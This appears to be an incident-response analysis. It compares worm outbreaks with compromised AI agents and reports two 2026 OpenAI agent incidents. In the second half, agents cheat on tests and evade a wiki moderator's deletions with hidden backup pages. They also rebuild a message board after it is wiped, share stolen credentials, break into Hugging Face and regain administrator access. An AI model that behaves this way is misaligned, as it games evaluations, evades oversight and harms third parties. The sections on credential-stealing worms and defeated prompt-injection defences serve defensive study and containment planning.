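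A related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised about 323 npm packages in May 2026. It edited the configuration file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run a command at the start of every session, and made a similar change to the settings of a popular code editor. Each time the command ran, it collected credentials again and looked for other projects to copy the worm into. A developer who replaced every stolen token but left these files alone could have the new tokens stolen at the start of the next session. Clearing the agent's conversation or replacing its model would not have helped, because the worm was ordinary code and didn't rely on influencing the model.

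| Case | Speed | Carrier | What stopped or limited it | What isolating one machine would have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | A single packet of data | It ran out of machines; filters later cut its traffic | Thousands of other infected machines within minutes |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 computers, with hospitals hit within hours | A program that exploited Windows file sharing | A registered domain, then patches | Other infected machines and unpatched ones |
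| NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | Much of a global company in a day | A program that used stolen logins | A rebuild of the Windows network | Stolen logins and other infected machines |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, 2025 | 796 packages | Infected packages and stolen publishing tokens | Required withdrawing packages and revoking tokens | The packages and the tokens |

### When disconnecting a machine triggers damage

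The WannaCry domain stopped the worm only on computers that could reach it. When Hutchins blocked the connection on his test machine, the worm encrypted the files. After he had registered the domain, disconnecting a computer from the internet could therefore put its files at risk. If a dormant copy of the worm then started, it would encrypt the files because it couldn't reach the domain, though it could no longer spread to outside machines. A security team that mistook the domain for the attackers' own server and blocked it would have created the same problem across a whole company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped prevent such mistakes.

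Shai-Hulud 2.0 was designed to destroy the files in the user's home directory if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. Cutting the network connection or revoking the tokens might create those conditions. Datadog's analysis doesn't show that every infected machine ran this part of the worm, but given the risk, it is safer to stop the malicious program before cutting its connections, or at the same time.

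An agent could respond badly to isolation even if nobody designed it to. It might treat a lost connection as a fault and look for another route, or hand the unfinished task to another agent along with the harmful instruction. Pausing the agent before cutting its links would avoid this. The pause must cover any scheduled jobs or programs the agent has started, because these can keep running after the model stops.

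### A response sequence for agents

*Compositional Threat Analysis* proposes a sequence for an incident in which many agents carry a hidden harmful instruction. It begins by removing the agents' ability to act and spread, before anyone knows where the instruction is:

1. Revoke the credentials of agents and automated services.
2. Block connections to the outside, and turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation.
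3. Make shared stores read-only, and isolate the affected agents and the machines they run on.
4. Preserve logs kept outside the agents' control, and record the exact versions of models, prompts, skills, memories and settings.
5. Rebuild each of these from a protected copy that is known to be clean.
6. Prevent restored agents from synchronising with contaminated ones.
7. Replace the credentials, test the agents, and return network access and messaging gradually.

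The main difference from NIST's general order is that revoking credentials comes first. The paper's reasoning is that harm can reach many agents without passing between them. For example, if a popular skill has already given a thousand agents the same hidden instruction, one widely shared document could trigger all of them. Cutting the links between agents would not prevent this, but revoking their authority to delete files would stop them from deleting any, however the trigger arrives.

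The paper gives a made-up example with two types of agent. Neither type could sustain an outbreak alone, but infections between the types raise R to 1.09. Restricting outside contact and preventing harmful content from persisting lower R to 0.38. The paper includes no experiments, so the sequence is still a reasoned proposal.

In the example of agents A, B and C, it would help in some places and need an addition in others. At minute 10, all three are infected, the harmful note is in the shared folder, and D hasn't read it yet.

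| Step | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | No agent can use payroll, email or other outside services | The agents can still exchange messages and read the folder |
| Turn off forwarding and synchronisation | B and C don't automatically pass the instruction on | The note and any messages already delivered |
| Make the folder read-only | Nobody can add another harmful note | D can still read the existing one |
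| Isolate A, B and C | They can't infect D directly | The note and the original document |
| Preserve logs | The operator can see who read the note | Nothing is clean yet |
| Rebuild from protected copies | The folder, memories and settings are clean | The original document, if agents can still open it |

Making a folder read-only prevents new contamination, but agents can still be infected by what is already there. Unless the operator also pauses D or blocks its access, D may read the note at minute 12 and become infected during the response. A stricter measure is to block agents from reading a suspect store until someone has checked it. That interrupts more work, so an operator with good records might block only the suspect note and anything derived from it.

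Preserving the logs early also conflicts with the instinct to reset an infected agent at once, because a reset erases the agent's context, which may hold the only evidence of what it read and whom it contacted. Saving a copy of the context first takes little time. The logs need separate credentials so that an infected agent can't alter them and the first step of the sequence doesn't stop the logging.

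The paper recommends rebuilding memories from records that show where each entry came from, instead of restoring the whole database without checking it. This is slower and depends on the tracing methods described in the previous section. Skills are easier to restore because the operator can reinstall a fixed version from a trusted list. The operator also has to check anything that runs at startup, where Mini Shai-Hulud placed its commands.

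The recovery system itself needs protection. A harmful instruction could lead agents to edit or delete their own backups if they have permission to, and automatic synchronisation could copy the contamination into the backups even without one. The paper recommends keeping backup credentials away from ordinary agents and storing at least one backup offline. Nelson and colleagues advise checking a backup for signs of compromise before restoring it, and checking the restored system again before use.

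The last step is gradual because a restored agent may still have the harmful instruction. If one of 50 restored agents has it and all 50 regain messaging at once, that agent can reach the other 49. If the operator first runs them separately on harmless test tasks, the operator may spot the infected one. A task might include a fake password, for example, that no agent should send anywhere. An agent whose instruction waits for a particular date or phrase could pass this test, so the operator would still need to limit what restored agents can do for a while.

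### How far the comparison holds

Agents have some practical advantages over office computers. An operator who controls the harness can pause an agent between steps, save its state and start a clean copy elsewhere. The operator can also run the infected copy in a closed environment to see what it does, and so doesn't have to choose between watching an intruder and containing it. Maersk needed weeks, a new Windows design and, by Banks's account, 10,000 extra people to recover. Restarting 1,000 agents from a clean configuration could take minutes if their memories and files were also clean, though checking them might take much longer.

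These advantages depend on control. When assistants belong to different people, no one can pause them all at once. The developers affected by Shai-Hulud had no shared way to do this either. A platform that runs agents for many customers could help, because it may see the same malicious skill in several places before any one customer understands the problem. Nelson and colleagues make this point about security providers, which can use what they learn from an attack on one client to protect the others.

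The comparison with worms is weakest on filtering. Moore and colleagues note that if Slammer had used the same port as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. Infected agents spread harmful text through the same messages and folders everyone else uses, and they may reword it as they pass it on.

Attackers can also reword text to get past a filter. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes work by Nasr and colleagues, who tested 12 defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Many of these defences had reportedly stopped almost every attack in their original tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. Some carriers have a fixed form, such as a particular skill, file or web address, and an operator can block those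 by exact match. For the rest, restricting what agents can do is more reliable than trying to recognise every harmful sentence.

Once a company had patched a computer against WannaCry, the worm could not enter it again through the same weakness, whereas an agent can be reinfected after it is reset. The closest thing to a patch for an agent is a change to the harness, such as preventing the agent from editing its configuration files. This blocks every version of the instruction from using those files, but the instruction can still arrive in messages.

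The lessons from the company cases apply least well to honest errors. A wrong supplier address that spreads through a team doesn't involve stolen passwords or an intruder evading detection, so revoking every credential would stop a lot of work for little benefit. Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction for much larger incidents, recommending automatic circuit breakers for accidents, which tend to stop when the connection between systems is broken, and escalating measures for an AI system that actively resists control. For the wrong address, pausing the agents that use it and correcting the shared record may be enough. An operator who can't yet tell an error from an attack could revoke only the credentials that allow irreversible actions, and restore them once the cause is clear.

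## Incidents involving AI agents on the open internet

People wrote the worms in the company cases, but in two incidents in 2026, OpenAI agents adopted unsafe strategies during ordinary training or testing and shared them with one another, apparently without any attacker. In the first, agents used a German wiki to exchange test answers. In the second, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During these incidents, people deleted pages, wiped a shared store and revoked credentials. The logs record what the agents did next, although neither incident was a controlled experiment.

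### A message board on a German wiki

DSEWiki, a wiki for software developers, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found thousands of posts there from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and published their report on September 4.

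Counts of the agents' posts range from more than 15,000 to about 18,000. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives the higher figure and reports that the agents signed with 3,700 different names. One agent can use several names, so the number of agents is unknown.

The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had asked the agents to look up information on the web within a time limit. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, infers from the posts that agents left answers for one another to beat the limit. The dates below come from his summary of the report, except those of the visits from OpenAI's addresses, which come from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*.

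| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents make test edits on a different wiki |
| May 24 | Agents start posting on DSEWiki |
| June 2 | A moderator notices the posts and clears them as spam |
| June 16 | Posting surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| June 19 | Agents notice the deletions and start making backup pages |
| June 21–22 | Someone visits the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses |
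| June 22 | Posting falls to zero |
| July 1–2 | Agents post briefly on a different topic |

On June 2, a moderator cleared the posts from a shared store, but the agents that wrote to it kept running. Two weeks later, the agents were making an edit every 47 seconds on average, day and night, which a person deleting pages by hand would struggle to keep up with.

The agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made copies with names starting with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. One agent posted a notice telling readers which copy to try if the page disappeared. The deleted text also survived in the wiki's edit history, and the researchers later used it to rebuild the pages.

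The moderator's response was reasonable for spam but dealt with only part of the problem. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nobody uncovered the agents' activity until late August. The first person to detect an outbreak may therefore be the owner of a shared store, who sees the harmful content but cannot identify or stop the agents behind it.

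### Why the posting stopped

The posting continued through almost three weeks of on-and-off deletion, then stopped all at once on June 22. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. The visits from OpenAI's addresses just before the posting stopped support this, and Mowshowitz takes them as evidence that the company knew about the wiki in June.

This is still an inference. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that its agents had used wikis as message boards. But the news site CTech notes that the company didn't immediately say what it had known about their behaviour. The agents could also have stopped because their training run or test had finished.

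Either way, the contrast suggests that stopping many agents together works better than deleting their messages while they run. But the halt may have been incomplete. Some agents returned to DSEWiki on July 1, and Byrd told Fortune (2026) that later findings pointed to activity both before and after the period in the original report. The fall to zero shows only that agents stopped posting on one wiki, and they may have continued elsewhere.

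### Too many sites for one moderator to clean

Within days, other people found traces of agents elsewhere. A Reuters story carried by Euronext in September reports that a software developer found them on at least 10 sites and that Von Arx's group counted credible finds on 23 previously unreported sites. Von Arx warned that all such estimates were incomplete.

Making DSEWiki read-only would therefore have stopped new posts there but left the agents other places to write. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DSEWiki, said OpenAI had not contacted him. He could remove pages but needed OpenAI to stop the agents, and OpenAI could not remove pages from other people's sites. Full containment required both to act, and each needed information that the other had.

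In a related case, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on October 5 that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent millions of requests to its servers. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the foundation discovered this without a report from OpenAI. After stopping the agents, someone would have to check these places too.

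### A message board that returned after a wipe

The Hugging Face incident began during ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents could all reach Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), an agent first left a message for others in Artifactory on May 12.

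OpenAI unintentionally wiped this message board in July. Heavy use by agents crashed the store on July 4. Over the next two days, staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and started an empty replacement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the loss of the messages as a side effect of this work. The company had also paused some tests, which it restarted on July 7.

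These steps covered much of the response sequence proposed for agents in the previous section. But agents were posting messages in the new store by the afternoon of July 8, about 19 hours after the restarted agents began to run. The 19-hour figure is based on the start time given in an outside investigation by two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations.

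*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents set up two boards that day. The agent that set up the second, which became the main one, didn't know about the first. This suggests that agents reinvented the idea, and that it could reappear without being preserved in an old message.

Wiping the store had not removed the agents' reasons for using it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and this led them to the store and to other agents.

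Training had probably made the behaviour more likely too. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training then reinforced the habit. The research model behind most of the incident was being trained while agents were using the earlier board. In terms of Wu and colleagues' model, the wipe removed one source of contagion without making new mutations rarer.

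### How fast the board grew

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. If growth was exponential over those three hours, the number of agents doubled about every 31 minutes. Growth then slowed sharply, and the total reached 76 agents after six hours. An early burst followed by a slowdown is unsurprising, because a public board can reach every agent that looks at the store.

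More agents joined when OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had taken part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

These figures are approximate. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that, apart from redactions marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

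The agents in the later batches started with clean contexts, but OpenAI connected them to a store full of infected messages. Fresh copies of isolated agents would face the same risk.

### What happened when most of the attackers stopped

The agents hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain information about how the test was scored. On July 10, one agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and shared them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read data from the company's servers. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents switched from other projects to the attack.

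At about 1:30 am UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all of the attack's central coordinators that the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know what it was. OpenAI had not yet connected its agents to the attack, so this was probably not a deliberate attempt to contain it.

The halt left the message board and the stolen credentials in place. Activity against Hugging Face fell considerably, partly because agents hadn't found what they wanted, but the remaining agents continued. Later on July 12, one downloaded a large private file, and on July 13 agents altered a private code repository. Hugging Face then locked them out. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's response included revoking the affected credentials, then replacing a wider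 set as a precaution.

Revoking credentials worked well against this part of the problem. Some agents found that their access had stopped working, and one told the others on the board that a stolen token was no longer valid. But the agents were still running inside OpenAI, and between July 13 and 19 they turned to the company's own systems.

The store also let later agents continue earlier work. According to Wijk and colleagues, a new group rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted the first group's method for signing messages. On July 19, agents running a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. Isolating every agent that ran the first model would not have prevented this, because the keys and code were in files that another model could read.

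### How long detection and shutdown took

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the board and to the test behind it, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

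Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19. Early on July 20, staff disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and shut down software they had left running. Later that day, OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and blocked the test from running at all.

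| Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First message to other agents, May 12 | The store is wiped, July 6 | Nearly 8 weeks |
| Alert that leads staff to the board, June 27 | The store is wiped, July 6 | 9 days |
| Messages return, July 8 | OpenAI disables the board, July 20 | More than 11 days |
| First command run on Hugging Face's servers, July 11 | OpenAI disables the board, July 20 | More than 8 days |
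| Final alert, July 19 | OpenAI disables the board, July 20 | About a day at most |
| Final alert, July 19 | OpenAI reports the model family shut down, July 23 | 4 days |
| Final alert, July 19 | OpenAI finds and stops one more version, July 29 | 10 days |

Most of the delay came before anyone decided to treat the agents' behaviour as serious. Staff then disabled the board within about a day. Finding every running copy took longer. OpenAI missed one version until July 29, which shows why an operator needs a complete list of running agents before an incident starts.

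OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the main board's early growth rate, about four agents would have been posting after one hour, compared with 53 after three hours. But the first 30 minutes begin only when the monitor detects something, so slow detection could still use up most of the available time.

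The company also says its current monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which might have prevented the attack. But the board could already have had more than 76 agents by then, so isolating the first one detected wouldn't have ended the outbreak. The June 27 alert shows that an alarm helps only if the people who receive it have clear instructions to stop the agents.

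### Whether earlier disclosure would have helped

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity first. This assumes that the company understood what was happening on DSEWiki in June, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Willison quotes a Reuters report citing unnamed sources who said OpenAI officials learned of the incident "weeks" before September 4. Those officials could have learned of it in August, after the attack, although other staff may have known sooner.

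Von Arx's claim is plausible, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Public attention might have made OpenAI treat the June 27 alert more seriously. But staff had already seen agents using an internal message board by then, and that alone didn't lead them to stop the test.

The critics have a stronger case about openness. OpenAI's detailed August 26 report left out DSEWiki, and the period the company set for the outside investigators began on June 26, four days after the main activity on the wiki ended. Mowshowitz calls this a cover-up, and also accuses the company of failing to disclose the incident in an August 31 reply to a letter from Congress. Reuters' sources said efforts inside OpenAI to investigate more widely had met resistance, including from legal advisers.

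OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation. It has acknowledged that it needs to expand its disclosure practices, and SiliconANGLE reports that the company promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Willison finds the idea of a cover-up puzzling because the evidence was on public websites. Whatever the motive, the silence hindered containment because the owners of the other sites didn't know what to look for.

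### Did the agents influence one another or act alike?

The Hugging Face logs contain clear cases of one agent influencing another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues also traced how agents copied the idea of keeping a personal mailbox on the board. One agent looked at another's mailbox and made its own about seven minutes after that mailbox had appeared.

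But two agents had already invented mailboxes, apparently independently. The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as aiming to learn about or reach the scoring system, but only 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour and 21 as mentioning helping other agents. Most seem to have joined because the board offered a way to reach a goal they already had.

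More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, but OpenAI found some that called the activity unethical and declined to join. Isolating every agent that had read the board would therefore also stop some that had refused to take part.

The wiki evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't have the agents' private reasoning. They know that agents answered one another's posts, but not how so many found the same obscure site. Wu and colleagues list three possible explanations: a hidden channel between agents, shared material in their tasks, and independent discovery. Willison suggests a fourth, that the model learned during training to look there.

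| How agents found the site | What isolating one early agent would do | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden channel between agents | Prevent the messages it had not yet sent | Close the channel |
| Shared material in their tasks | Very little | Change the tasks |
| Independent discovery | Very little | Block access to the site |
| Training | Very little | Withdraw or retrain the model |

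The last possibility is the hardest for an operator to deal with, because neither a reset nor cleaning changes what the model learned in training. Mowshowitz thinks the wiki episode explains why messages on the main Hugging Face board began with "zz", much like the wiki's backup pages. The resemblance could reflect something the models learned, but agents could also have chosen "zz" separately each time because it comes last alphabetically.

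### Would isolating one agent early have mattered?

In the Hugging Face incident, isolating the most obvious agent, the founder of the main board, might not have contained the problem. Stopping it before its first message would have prevented the board that most agents used, but other agents had set up a board a few hours earlier, and more agents might have gathered there instead. The founder also gave its notes to a second agent after about ten hours, so if it had been isolated later, the second agent would still have had them.

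That second agent had the same task and much more time. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Isolating it might have slowed several projects, but it wasn't a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack might still have gone ahead.

Isolating the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials would probably have done more, because it also discovered the first way into the company's servers, and hundreds of agents joined after its method reached the board. Without that agent, the attack would probably have started later, but it might still have happened, because agents on unrelated work had found other exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. The agent posted the credentials as soon as it had checked them, so an operator would have had to isolate it while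 it was still searching.
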